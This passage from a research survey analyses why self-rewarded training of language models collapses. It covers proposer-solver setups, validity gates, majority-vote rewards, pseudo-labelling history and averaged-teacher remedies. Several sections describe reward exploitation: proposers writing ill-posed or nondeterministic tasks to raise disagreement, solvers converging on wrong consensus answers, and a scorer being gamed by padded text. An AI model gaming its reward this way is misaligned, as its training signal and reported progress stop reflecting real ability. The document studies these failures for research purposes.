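Huang and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions, those without missing conditions, contradictions or ambiguous definitions, fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. In round five, only 27.6% of the questions that passed the agreement filter were valid, so the filter made the training data worse, although they had expected it to remove ill-posed questions.

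The proposer's reward is a likely reason. It is highest when the solver's answers are evenly split, and a question with no definite answer can split them as evenly as a difficult one. The filter then also selects for questions that split the solver's answers.

To measure the effect of invalid questions, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions, of which 507 were invalid. In one version, GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid questions. The model's final score was 49.9% with the repaired set and 46.5% with the original. Invalid questions therefore account for some of the decline, but this 3.4-point difference is much smaller than the fall over ten rounds.

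The questions also became repetitive. In round five, three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample from the training data. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so it split the most common type into 22 apparently different groups. *R-Diverse* likewise attributes R-Zero's decline to questions that look varied but repeat the same underlying patterns.

By round ten, the answers had failed too. Even on valid questions, the majority answer was correct only 2% of the time.

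### An experiment that separates the gate from the reward

These systems differ in too many ways for a comparison to show whether the choice of tasks or the reward matters more. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both the proposer, which writes a Python program and an input, and the solver, which predicts the output.

The solver earned either a true reward, for matching Python's output, or an agreement reward, which here counted all 16 rollouts in the group, including the one being scored.

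The proposer's reward is $1-\hat\alpha$, where $\hat\alpha$ is the solver's accuracy over eight new attempts. Pu and colleagues measured this accuracy against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed. Unlike the reward in *Absolute Zero*, this formula gives the full reward to a task the solver never gets right.

A data gate admits a task to the training pool only if its program runs successfully and gives the same output twice. When the gate is off, any response in a readable format enters.

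They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two integer variables. With $x=2$ and $y=3$, for example, `ADD(x, MUL(x, y))` evaluates to 8. Every valid expression has exactly one integer value, and the model cannot have seen the language before. Here the gate rejects expressions that fail on any of 25 test inputs, for instance by dividing by zero.

The table shows accuracy after training. Before training, it was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the small language.

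| Gate | Proposer's tasks scored against | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | True | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

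On Python, every run that used the gate learned, and every run without it collapsed. With the gate, an agreement reward did almost as well as the true reward. The same pattern appeared when the models had to predict inputs or write code.

The results on the small language are less clear. Each figure comes from 150 test expressions, so its standard error is about 0.04. The three runs with the gate probably improved, but they are hard to distinguish from the ungated run that reached 0.58.

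### Two routes to failure

Without the gate, solvers rewarded for agreement learned to agree on wrong answers. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy. On Python, the gap reached almost 1.0, its maximum, within about 200 steps, by which point the rollouts agreed on nearly every task and were nearly always wrong. The gap also grew on the small language, though less, so quirks of Python cannot be the whole cause.

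Solvers with a true reward failed differently. The proposer began to write programs whose output changed from run to run because it depended on random hashing, the display of decimal numbers or side effects. The proposer's reward rises as the solver's accuracy falls, so such programs increase it. But no answer to them is reliably right, so the solver's reward carries little information. The small language has no such programs, and solvers with a true reward stayed near their starting accuracy in it.

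An uninformative reward, like a random one, leaves the average policy gradient at zero. This explains why the Python solver stopped learning, but not why its accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero. Shared parameters could explain the drop, since updates that train the model to write unpredictable programs also change how it answers. R-Zero's earlier decline with one shared model is consistent with this, but Pu and colleagues did not test separate models.

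### Why a truthful proposer may speed up collapse

Without the gate, and with an agreement reward for the solver, the Python run whose proposer had access to true outputs collapsed in fewer steps than the run whose proposer relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, because one would expect access to true outputs to make training safer. With the gate on, training with the same pair of rewards was stable.

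They argue that a proposer scored against true outputs writes cleaner, better-structured programs. Rollouts agree more easily on these programs, so the better tasks only make the solver reach full agreement on a wrong answer sooner.

This explanation is tentative. Pu and colleagues say elsewhere that agreement is easiest to maximise on ambiguous tasks, which suggests the opposite. On the small language, the run with the truthful proposer also ended with higher accuracy (0.38 versus 0.18). The paradox concerns speed rather than the endpoint, but these results give little reason to expect it in general.

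### Letting some failed programs through

Pu and colleagues then weakened the gate gradually. It still admitted every program that passed the check, but also admitted each failed program with probability $\varepsilon$, the leak rate. The solver used the agreement reward, and the proposer relied on its own claims.

As the leak rate rose, the training signals became unreliable before validation accuracy collapsed. Raising the leak rate from 0 to 0.05 increased the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44, while validation accuracy on output prediction barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Validation accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 0.20, but only 0.004 at 0.40.

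The model could no longer do the task it was training on, but a broader validation score that included other kinds of task did not reflect this collapse. At a leak rate of 0.40, the broader score was 0.329, slightly above its value before training, and it fell below that value only at a leak rate of 0.70.

A small leak rate can admit many invalid tasks, because $\varepsilon$ is a share of the failed programs, not of the training pool. If 90% of proposals failed the check, a leak rate of 0.05 would make about 31% of the newly admitted tasks invalid. This may be why the training gap grew so early.

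Weakening the gate later did not help either. In one run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then had a leak rate of 0.05. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate and, surprisingly, 0.668 with the same leak from the start. Either a late leak does more harm or results vary considerably between runs, in which case the thresholds are only approximate.

Even with a strict gate, the model stopped improving at around step 440. It learned quickly for the first 160 steps, then more slowly while it reused old tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. A looser gate did not prevent the plateau, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

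### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate, rather than the reward, determines whether this kind of training is stable. The Python results support this. Removing the gate lowered accuracy by about 0.7, while replacing the solver's true reward with one based on agreement lowered it by only 0.04.

But the gate relies on a Python interpreter, an outside check that training cannot change. A gated run with an agreement reward therefore still uses outside information about which tasks are sound, though not about which answers are right. There is also little practical reason to withhold the answers in this setting, because the interpreter has already produced the correct output once it has run a program twice, and a true reward would take almost no extra computation.

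On the small language, the reward mattered a lot. Without the gate, solvers with true rewards scored 0.50 and 0.58, while those with agreement rewards scored 0.38 and 0.18. Pu and colleagues reply that the language itself acts as a gate, because its expressions cannot have ambiguous values. That is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to tasks with no stable answer, where a true reward fails without a gate. On tasks with a stable answer, either a gate or a true reward was enough to prevent collapse.

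An agreement-based reward can also fail when the tasks are sound. The long majority-reward run on the DAPO problems collapsed even though people had written the problems and supplied the answers. Its accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems. Pu and colleagues trained on at most 5,600 problems (700 steps of eight), so their gated runs may have ended too early to show the same decline.

The kind of gate also matters. Filtering by agreement protected SeRL but worsened R-Zero's data. A plausible reason is that SeRL's problems imitate human-written examples and its proposer gets no reward for causing disagreement, so a split vote more often means the problem is hard. R-Zero trains its proposer to produce split votes, so they are a poor test of quality there.

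Li and colleagues built a filter for math questions, which no interpreter can check. They first trained the solver to label broken questions as invalid. During later training, the solver votes nine times on each new question. If most votes are "invalid", the question is rejected and the proposer loses reward. A frozen copy of the starting model also compares each question with eight others to detect repeated types.

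The solver still learned from majority votes, yet its score reached 51.9% in round ten, the highest of the run. Training collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, whereas removing the repetition check caused only a mild decline and left the solver above the starting model. This supports Pu and colleagues' emphasis on task quality, but the validity check also needed outside help. GPT-5.6-Sol supplied the labels that taught the solver to recognise broken questions, and every round of training included some of those examples.

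## How does this differ from teacher-student pseudo-labelling?

Researchers trained image classifiers on the classifiers' own predictions long before they tried the same with language models. In semi-supervised learning, a model learns from a small set of labelled examples and a much larger set of unlabelled ones. Many methods use a teacher, which predicts labels for the unlabelled examples, and a student, which trains on these pseudo-labels. The teacher and the student may be separate networks or one network in both roles.

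The main danger in pseudo-labelling is confirmation bias, in which a model learns its own errors. If the teacher mislabels an image, the student learns the mistake and may later repeat it with more confidence. Language models that train on self-generated rewards face the same danger, usually without the labelled examples that limit such errors in pseudo-labelling.

### Pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation

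The entropy minimisation method that Grandvalet and Bengio proposed in 2004 maximises

$$\sum_{\text{labelled}}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}H\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term fits the known labels. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards confident predictions on the unlabelled examples. This helps when the classes overlap little, because the classifier can then be confident about nearly every example only if the boundary between classes lies where examples are rare. When the classes overlap heavily, the second term makes the classifier overconfident.

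Lee's 2013 pseudo-labelling method treats the network's most probable class for each unlabelled example as the true label, trains on it with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and recomputes the label after every update. It can't detect wrong labels, so it guards against them by giving the unlabelled examples no weight until the network has learned something from the labelled ones. On handwritten digits with 100 labelled examples, pseudo-labels reduced the error rate from about 22% to 16%.

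Arazo and colleagues (2020), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that plain pseudo-labelling overfits to its wrong labels. Training on blends of two images and their labels reduced this overfitting, as did including a minimum number of labelled examples in every batch. Their loss also penalises a network for assigning all examples to the same class.

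### Noisy Student, Mean Teacher and FixMatch

Later methods try to make the teacher better than the student, or the student's task harder than the teacher's.

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2020) did both in *Self-Training with Noisy Student Improves ImageNet Classification*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a teacher on labelled images.
2. Have the teacher label 300 million other images, without any added noise.
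3. Train a new student, at least as large as the teacher, on both sets of images. Distort the images and randomly disable parts of the student during training.
4. Make the student the next teacher and repeat.

Because of the noise, the student has to give a distorted image the label that the teacher gave the clean one. It therefore cannot simply copy the teacher's computation, and training favours features that survive distortion. The final model reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image set with 1,000 classes. This was 2 points higher than the previous best model, which had needed 3.5 billion weakly labelled images.

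Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean Teachers Are Better Role Models*, update the teacher at every step. Its parameters $\theta'$ are a moving average of the student's parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta'_t=\alpha\,\theta'_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

With $\alpha=0.999$, the teacher averages the student's weights over roughly the last 1,000 updates, so one bad update hardly changes its labels. Some training methods for language models also use moving-average teachers. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities when the two networks see differently distorted copies of the same image. If the probabilities already match, this part of the loss is zero, even when both networks are uncertain. Tarvainen and Valpola warn that giving teacher-generated targets too much weight stops a model from learning new information, and they call this confirmation bias.

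*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) uses one network and two versions of each unlabelled image. The network predicts a label for a slightly altered version. If its confidence is at least 0.95, it trains to predict the same label for a heavily distorted version. Otherwise, it skips the image. With 250 labelled images in total, FixMatch reached 94.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

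The threshold removes many wrong labels, but not those predicted with high confidence. All three methods also keep training on correctly labelled images, which limits how far a shared error can spread.

### What theory requires for self-training to help

A student that copies its teacher exactly learns nothing, so a useful theory has to explain why a student would correct some of the teacher's mistakes. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2021) explain this for a student that fits the pseudo-labels as well as it can while giving similar inputs the same label.

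The main assumption, expansion, is that any small group of examples within a class has many neighbours outside the group. If the group's neighbourhood is always at least $c$ times as large as the group, a cluster of mislabelled images lies among many correctly labelled ones. To copy the error, the student would have to either mislabel those neighbours too or treat similar images differently, so correcting it gives a lower training loss.

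Let $\mu$ be the share of examples that lie too close to another class. The theorem bounds the student's error rate by

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{student}}\le\frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{teacher}}+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

The bound applies when $c$ exceeds 3 and the teacher mislabels less than a third of every class. The $c$ used in the bound also cannot exceed 1 divided by the teacher's highest error rate in any class. If the teacher mislabels 10% of each class, $c=10$, and the classes don't overlap, the student's error is at most 2.2%.

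These conditions are hard to carry over to mathematics problems. Slightly blurring an image of a cat doesn't change its label, but changing one number in a problem usually changes the answer. A majority reward is based on agreement among several responses to the same problem, so a wrong answer has no correctly labelled neighbours to correct it. Training on other problems can still correct it through shared parameters, as happened in the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, but the expansion theorem does not cover this effect.

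*Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives two simpler conditions under which self-training could match fully supervised learning: the model's confident predictions must be correct, and training on them must make the model confident about the remaining examples. Self-rewarded language models often meet the second condition but not the first.

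### Test-time adaptation

One branch of this literature uses no labelled data during training. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) adapts a trained classifier to unfamiliar test images, such as blurred or noisy photographs, by minimising the entropy of its predictions on each batch. It adjusts only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers, which are less than 1% of the network's parameters.

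For a single image, the easiest way to minimise entropy is to give the most probable class all the probability. Tent therefore optimises shared parameters over a batch of images. This prevents the trivial solution for each image separately, but the entropy is also zero if the model gives every image the same class with probability 1.

In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu and colleagues (2023) observed networks collapsing to a single class, and found adaptation unstable with very small batches, mixed kinds of distortion or an uneven order of classes. In *RDumb*, Press and colleagues (2023) ran longer tests and found that nearly all the leading methods eventually did worse than an unadapted classifier. Resetting the network to its original parameters at regular intervals worked as well as those methods or better.

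Policy collapse is therefore not unique to reinforcement learning or language models. Tent also fits Ding's account of a push that all problems share.

### The methods compared

| | Teacher-student pseudo-labelling | Test-time adaptation | Self-rewarded language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data during training | Usually in every batch | None | Usually none |
| Origin of the inputs | Existing images, randomly distorted | Incoming test images | Existing or model-written prompts, with responses from the current model |
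| Possible outputs | A fixed list, often 10 to 1,000 classes | The same fixed list | Text of almost any content and length |
| Effect of an update | Imitates a label | Makes the prediction more certain | Favours responses that score above others in their group |
| How often the teacher changes | Every round or every update | Every update | Every update, or every round with DPO |
| Whether the student restarts | In Noisy Student, but not in Mean Teacher or FixMatch | Only if someone resets it | Rarely |
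| What resists a constant answer | Labelled examples, sometimes a penalty on unbalanced classes | Few adjustable parameters | A KL penalty, if there is one |

The greatest difference is that teacher-student pseudo-labelling also trains on labelled examples, which penalise a model for giving the same answer to everything. Suppose a classifier for ten equally common classes gives one class a probability of 0.99 for every image and splits the rest evenly. Its loss on its own pseudo-labels is close to zero, but its average loss on the labelled images is about 6.1, compared with 2.3 if it gave every class the same probability. Under a majority reward, there are no labelled examples to penalise a policy that always answers 1.

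The size of the output space matters too. A classifier can compute a probability for every class, so training can directly measure and penalise an imbalance between classes. Final answers to mathematics problems don't come from a fixed list, and nobody knows in advance how often each answer should occur.

Imitation with cross-entropy can also raise the probability of a label that the student would almost never produce, whereas a reward acts only on sampled responses. An answer with probability 0.001 appears in only about 3% of groups of 32 rollouts.

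The columns have exceptions. Lee's method and FixMatch change their labels at every update, much as a majority reward in GRPO does, yet they stay stable with labelled data. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model began with human-written examples, and Kimi K2's judge keeps learning from verifiable rewards. The 2022 method fine-tuned a language model on reasoning that led to its majority answer, which is imitation and therefore closer to the older methods than to reinforcement learning. A frequently changing teacher is therefore not enough to cause collapse. The risk is greater when there are also no correct labels and a constant answer earns the full reward.

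### How hard each method pushes an uncertain answer

A problem with two possible answers shows how the updates differ. Let $p$ be the model's probability of the answer it prefers. Cross-entropy on that answer pushes its logit up by $1-p$. With three rollouts and the simplest policy gradient, the majority reward pushes it up by $p(1-p)(2p-1)$ on average, the drift that Ding derived. With a very large group of rollouts, the majority reward pushes it up by $p(1-p)$. Entropy minimisation pushes it up by $p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

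| Probability of the preferred answer | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the preferred answer | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Entropy minimisation | 0.050 | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| Majority reward, three rollouts | 0.025 | 0.084 | 0.043 |
| Majority reward, very large group | 0.248 | 0.210 | 0.048 |

Cross-entropy updates the model most strongly where it is least certain. At $p=0.55$, its update is 18 times as large as the one from the three-rollout majority reward, but at $p=0.95$ the two are nearly equal.

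Most of this gap comes from how the method chooses the label. At $p=0.55$, the less likely answer wins a vote of three about 43% of the time, and updates in its favour nearly cancel the others. If cross-entropy used the winner of a three-rollout vote as its label, its average push would be

$$p^2(3-2p)-p=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

which is exactly the push of the majority reward. A reward is therefore not inherently gentler than imitation. With a very large group, the vote nearly always picks the preferred answer and the push at 0.55 rises tenfold, to 0.248. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would double it again, to about 0.50, and would raise the push at 0.95 to 0.22, more than four times that of cross-entropy.

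Pseudo-labelling needs confidence thresholds because the labels a model is least sure of are wrong most often and cause the largest updates. If the model's probabilities are accurate, 45% of its preferred answers at $p=0.55$ are wrong, and the cross-entropy gradient on each answer's logit has magnitude 0.45. With a threshold of 0.95, at most 5% of the retained labels are wrong, and the gradient is at most 0.05.

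If the student saw the same input as the teacher, most of the learning signal would also disappear. Distorting the student's input restores it. In FixMatch, a network might give a class a probability of 0.97 on the slightly altered image but only 0.60 on the heavily distorted one. The cross-entropy gradient on that class's logit then has magnitude 0.40 instead of 0.03, and the label is probably right. An ordinary majority reward has no equivalent to this distortion, because every rollout answers the same prompt. Its signal comes from disagreement among the rollouts, so it is weak when the vote is most trustworthy.

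Sampling noise in the votes slows the drift on uncertain problems, which leaves time for training on other problems to correct a wrong majority, but it can also give the lead to an answer that started behind. Wilson and colleagues show that flipping each reward independently with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies the expected update by $1-2\varepsilon$. Random errors in 30% of the rewards would shrink the expected update to 40% of its size.

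When the errors instead depended on response length, the cosine between the expected update and the correct one fell to 0.77 with 10% of rewards wrong, 0.29 with 20% and −0.13 with 31%. A confidence threshold could therefore backfire if the errors that pass it share a cause. In the same experiments, a vote weighted by self-certainty had a cosine of 0.975, slightly but measurably below the 0.997 of an ordinary majority vote.

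### Stored labels and recomputed labels

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tests whether changing labels cause the instability by comparing SRT, which recomputes the majority answer at every step, with a version that uses fixed labels. The fixed label for each problem was the majority answer among samples drawn from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, and the model was then trained by reinforcement learning to match it. Training with fixed labels was much more stable than SRT, and performance was comparable.

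Both versions train on the current model's own responses and use labels from the model itself, many of them wrong. They differ only in label recomputation. The result suggests that neither wrong labels nor training on self-generated responses is enough to cause the collapse, and that the feedback from the policy to its labels plays a central part.

If 2% of the stored labels are 1, a policy that answers 1 to every problem earns an average reward of 0.02. If the labels are instead recomputed as the majority answer among the policy's own rollouts, the same policy earns an average reward of 1. Stored labels are a fixed answer key with some errors, and the best policy under that key still has to give different answers to different problems.

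Freezing part of the reward does not always help. The frozen self-certainty scorer of Zhao, Kang and colleagues still had to score new text, so the policy could raise its reward by padding that text. Padding does not raise a reward based on a stored answer, because the policy earns that reward only when its final answer matches.

A wrong stored label, however, stays wrong even if the majority answer later becomes correct. Wilson and colleagues report that labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as current majority votes but produced far less of the update that correct labels would give. They conclude that labels should come from the current policy, which seems to contradict the SRT experiment.

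The two findings may concern different things. Wilson and colleagues measured how useful the updates were in short runs that had not collapsed, whereas the SRT comparison tracked accuracy over runs long enough for stability to matter. Stored labels could give a weaker signal that remains safe for longer. However, the SRT experiment used only one model and did not test labels refreshed at intermediate rates, so it does not show how often a run can recompute labels and remain stable. It also did not test the other safeguards in the older methods, such as using labelled examples or restarting the student.

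### Pretrained models and pseudo-labelled reasoning

The older methods mostly trained networks from scratch, and their advantage shrinks when the network is already pretrained. Zhang and colleagues tested four semi-supervised methods, including FixMatch, on two large pretrained image models, using six datasets with 1 to 80 labelled images per class. Fine-tuning on the labelled images alone often matched or beat the methods that also used unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues suspect that noisy pseudo-labels damage a pretrained model's general abilities when training can change all its parameters.

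Training a student on the combined predictions of several pretrained models, each fine-tuned differently, gave better results. The models had similar accuracy but made different mistakes, so combining them removed some errors that a single teacher would have passed on. A majority vote among one language model's rollouts lacks that variety.

*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Shi, 2025) found that, on language tasks, continued pre-training on unlabelled text from the task outperformed the leading semi-supervised methods. In its basic form, continued pre-training trains the model to predict the text itself, so it uses no pseudo-labels that could be wrong.

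For reasoning problems, a pseudo-label can include the reasoning as well as the answer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (He, Liu and Sanchez, 2026) calls this semi-supervised chain-of-thought learning. The method samples several solutions to each unlabelled question and calculates the entropy of the final answers, divided by the logarithm of the number of samples $K$. If this value is at most a threshold $\delta$, the method keeps the shortest solution that reaches the majority answer. This rule guarantees that at least a fraction $K^{-\delta}$ of the samples reach the majority answer. With three samples, any threshold below 0.63 therefore requires at least two to agree.

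They tested the filter on four small sets of arithmetic questions, using the accepted solutions as examples in the prompt.

| | Accepted questions | Accepted answers that were correct | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 35 of 45 | 97.1% | 88% | 86% |
| SVAMP | 81 of 90 | 96.3% | 90% | 92% |
| GSM8K | 81 of 90 | 91.4% | 89% | 90% |
| MultiArith | 90 of 90 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

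The filter looks accurate partly because the model already answered most questions correctly. On GSM8K, filtering raised the share of correct answers only from about 89% to 91%. Accuracy changed by one or two questions per set. The model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, which answer entropy does not detect.

The experiment changed no model parameters, so it cannot show whether training on these solutions would cause confirmation bias. He and colleagues propose a training loss that combines labelled questions with accepted solutions, weighted by how strongly the samples agree, but they have not tested it. Training with this loss would restore the labelled examples that self-rewarded training usually lacks.

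### Recursive-training collapse

"Model collapse" often refers to a different process, in which developers train successive generative models on text or images from earlier ones. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that rare content disappears first and that later models produce a narrower range of outputs. This process has no reward favouring particular outputs, and the loss of variety comes largely from imitating a finite sample.

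A phrase with probability 0.001 is missing from 37% of samples of 1,000 phrases. A model that fits such a sample exactly never produces the phrase, and neither do later models trained only on its output.

The same process on a two-answer problem behaves very differently from a majority reward. Suppose each new model copies the answer frequencies in $n$ samples from the last one. The probability $p$ of an answer then drifts at random, with no change on average, while the expected diversity shrinks slowly:

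$$\mathbb{E}[p_t(1-p_t)]=p_0(1-p_0)\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t$$

With $n=1{,}000$, it takes about 693 generations to halve it. An answer that starts with probability 0.55 eventually takes over in 55% of runs. Under a majority reward with large groups, that answer would take over in nearly all runs, and much sooner.

Real data can stop the random drift. In Hardt's idealised mixture of real and generated text, if 10% of the text in each round is real, the difference from the real distribution shrinks by 10% per round, falling to about a tenth after 22 rounds. The difference still shrinks towards zero if the real share decreases over time, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds is infinite.

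Keeping all earlier generated text makes recovery far slower. If each round adds the same amount of data to the pool and 10% of each addition is real, the difference shrinks roughly as $t^{-0.1}$ after $t$ rounds. Reducing it to a tenth of its size takes about ten billion times as many rounds.

In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) ask whether learning becomes impossible in principle when a model's training data includes its own outputs. In their setting, an adversary chooses a language unknown to the generator and reveals sentences from it one at a time, but may also replay the generator's earlier outputs, including ones that aren't in the language. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only new sentences that are in the language.

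Whether replay makes the task harder depends on the guarantee required. It does not if the generator must succeed after a fixed number of different examples that is the same for every language, because the generator can limit its early outputs and leave the adversary few errors to replay. If the number may depend on the language, replay makes some countable collections of languages impossible to learn with this guarantee, although the generator can still eventually succeed on every countable collection, with no set number of examples. These results assume unlimited computation and worst-case data, so they do not predict how fast a real model would deteriorate.

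The remedy for recursive training does not carry over directly to self-generated rewards, because real text shows a model what it should produce, while a real mathematics problem without its answer supplies only a prompt. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* leaves open how far findings about recursive training apply to reinforcement learning, and Ding treats the two failures as related but distinct.

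## Which changes to the algorithm delay or prevent collapse?

He et al. tuned the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for a majority-vote reward, but their model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Other researchers have changed the algorithm itself. Some take the votes from a copy of the model that updates more slowly, from answers to a reworded question, or from several models at once. Others train on easier problems or reward rare answers.

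### Votes from a slowly averaged copy

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, apply the moving-average teacher from image classification to majority rewards. Each training step of their method Co-rewarding-II has four parts:

1. The policy and the teacher each generate eight rollouts per problem.
2. The teacher's most common answer becomes the label.
3. Each of the policy's rollouts earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.
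4. The teacher keeps a share α of its old parameters and takes the rest from the policy.

The share α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher follows the policy fairly closely at first and hardly changes by the end. With this schedule, the starting model still makes up about 22% of the teacher after 300 steps. The teacher is also the reference for the KL penalty, so the penalty no longer ties the policy to the starting model.

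*M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes only a quarter of the votes from the averaged copy. With 32 votes per problem, 24 come from the current policy and 8 from the copy. Suppose 12 of the policy's rollouts give the answer 1, six give 15 and six give other answers. If all 8 of the copy's rollouts give 15, then 15 wins by 14 votes to 12. But if 18 of the policy's rollouts give 1, the copy cannot change the result. Co-rewarding-II does not count the policy's answers, so they cannot outnumber the teacher's.

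Before the vote, M-GRPO also discards rollouts with unusually low entropy, because they often come from an overconfident policy. The cutoff is $Q_1-0.75\,(Q_3-Q_1)$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of the rollout entropies for a problem. With quartiles of 0.30 and 0.50, the filter removes rollouts with an entropy below 0.15.

### Why a slower reward can help

When the answer 1 starts to spread across problems, rewards based on the current policy's votes reinforce it at once. A slow teacher still votes much as it did before, so the extra answers of 1 mostly receive no reward, and training makes them less likely again.

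A simple model shows how long this protection lasts. Let $w$ be the policy's shift towards the shared answer and $v$ the teacher's shift. The teacher's votes pull the policy along at a rate $A$, and the cost of disagreeing with the teacher pulls it back at a rate $B$:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=Av-Bw,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=(1-\alpha)(w-v)$$

If the current policy casts the votes, $v$ equals $w$ and the shift grows at the rate $A-B$. If the teacher is frozen, $v$ stays at zero and the shift decays at the rate $B$. The table uses the made-up values $A=0.03$ and $B=0.01$ per step.

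| Source of the votes | Time for the shared shift to double |
|---|---|
| Current policy | 35 steps |
| Averaged teacher, α = 0.99 | 95 steps |
| Averaged teacher, α = 0.999 | about 440 steps |
| Averaged teacher, α = 0.9999 | about 3,600 steps |
| Frozen starting model | Never (it halves every 69 steps) |

As long as $A$ is larger than $B$, the shift keeps growing for any α below 1, so averaging in this model delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. The delay could still be enough in practice if the language model converges on a separate answer for each problem in the meantime, because in Ding's theory the shared push then fades.

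### Results with averaged teachers

Zhang and colleagues trained models on MATH and on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,100 DAPO problems in English. In the validation curves they show, training collapsed on both sets with the majority, entropy and self-certainty rewards but stayed stable with Co-rewarding-II. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 after training on DAPO-14k. Co-rewarding-I uses reworded questions, and Co-rewarding-III uses both reworded questions and the averaged teacher.

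| | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 71.2% | 39.2% |
| Majority reward | 78.6% | 73.4% | 42.8% |
| Co-rewarding-I | 78.4% | 73.8% | 46.0% |
| Co-rewarding-II | 80.6% | 77.8% | 49.8% |
| Co-rewarding-III | 81.6% | 79.2% | 48.6% |
| Answer-key reward | 86.6% | 83.6% | 49.4% |

The scores for the majority reward are too high to come from collapsed models, so they are probably from earlier checkpoints. If so, the table understates how much stability helps. On the two Qwen models, Co-rewarding-II still scored about 6 points below training with the answer key.

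The teacher has to keep learning. With a frozen teacher, accuracy on MATH-500 was 78.0% instead of 80.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base and 45.0% instead of 49.8% for Llama. Zhang and colleagues also found that labels from the averaged teacher became steadily more accurate, while the accuracy of labels from a frozen teacher hardly changed. Labels from the current policy improved briefly, and then almost none were correct. Like the stored labels in the SRT experiment, a frozen teacher's labels are stable but cannot improve with the policy.

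Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH training problems. With an ordinary majority reward, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 79.2% and ended at 47.5%. With M-GRPO, it ended at 79.75%, only slightly above that peak, but without using correct answers to choose a checkpoint. A run that appears to have used the averaged copy without the entropy filter ended at 79.7%, so the copy probably accounts for most of the stability.

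Bai and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts in each group under the ordinary majority reward. Larger groups delayed collapse in their experiments, whereas He and colleagues found that larger groups made it happen sooner. The two teams used different models and problems, so the effect of group size may depend on either. Neither team found a group size that prevented collapse in long runs.

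### When the reward should change faster than the policy

Some theory supports the opposite order, with the reward model learning faster than the policy. Two-timescale stochastic approximation describes systems with two learning parts, one of which learns so much faster that it nearly settles before the other moves far. If the reward model is the faster part, the policy always trains on scores that suit its current behaviour. Ackermann and colleagues refitted their reward model at intervals for a similar reason.

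Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, applies this theory to an agent built around a frozen language model. The policy chooses which of several strategy instructions to add to the prompt, and a learned reward model scores the instructions. Sengupta wants the reward model to settle faster than the policy can exploit it. But the step sizes in round $t$ do the reverse:

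$$a_{\text{reward}}=\tfrac12(t+1)^{-1},\qquad a_{\text{policy}}=\tfrac12(t+1)^{-0.7}$$

After 1,000 rounds, the reward model's step is about an eighth as large as the policy's. As further safeguards, each update pulls the reward model towards a fixed anchor, and a statistical test rejects updates that move it too far from that anchor. Sengupta conjectures that the combined system converges.

Whether the reward model should learn faster or slower than the policy probably depends on what the reward model learns from. If it learns from new human comparisons, learning faster keeps it accurate on the policy's latest responses. A teacher that learns only from the policy gets no new human information, and the faster it follows the policy, the closer its votes come to an ordinary majority reward, under which training collapses.

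### Asking the same question in different words

Co-rewarding-I is meant to catch answers that depend on how a question is worded. An outside model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites every training question without changing its meaning. The policy then answers each version eight times, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other.

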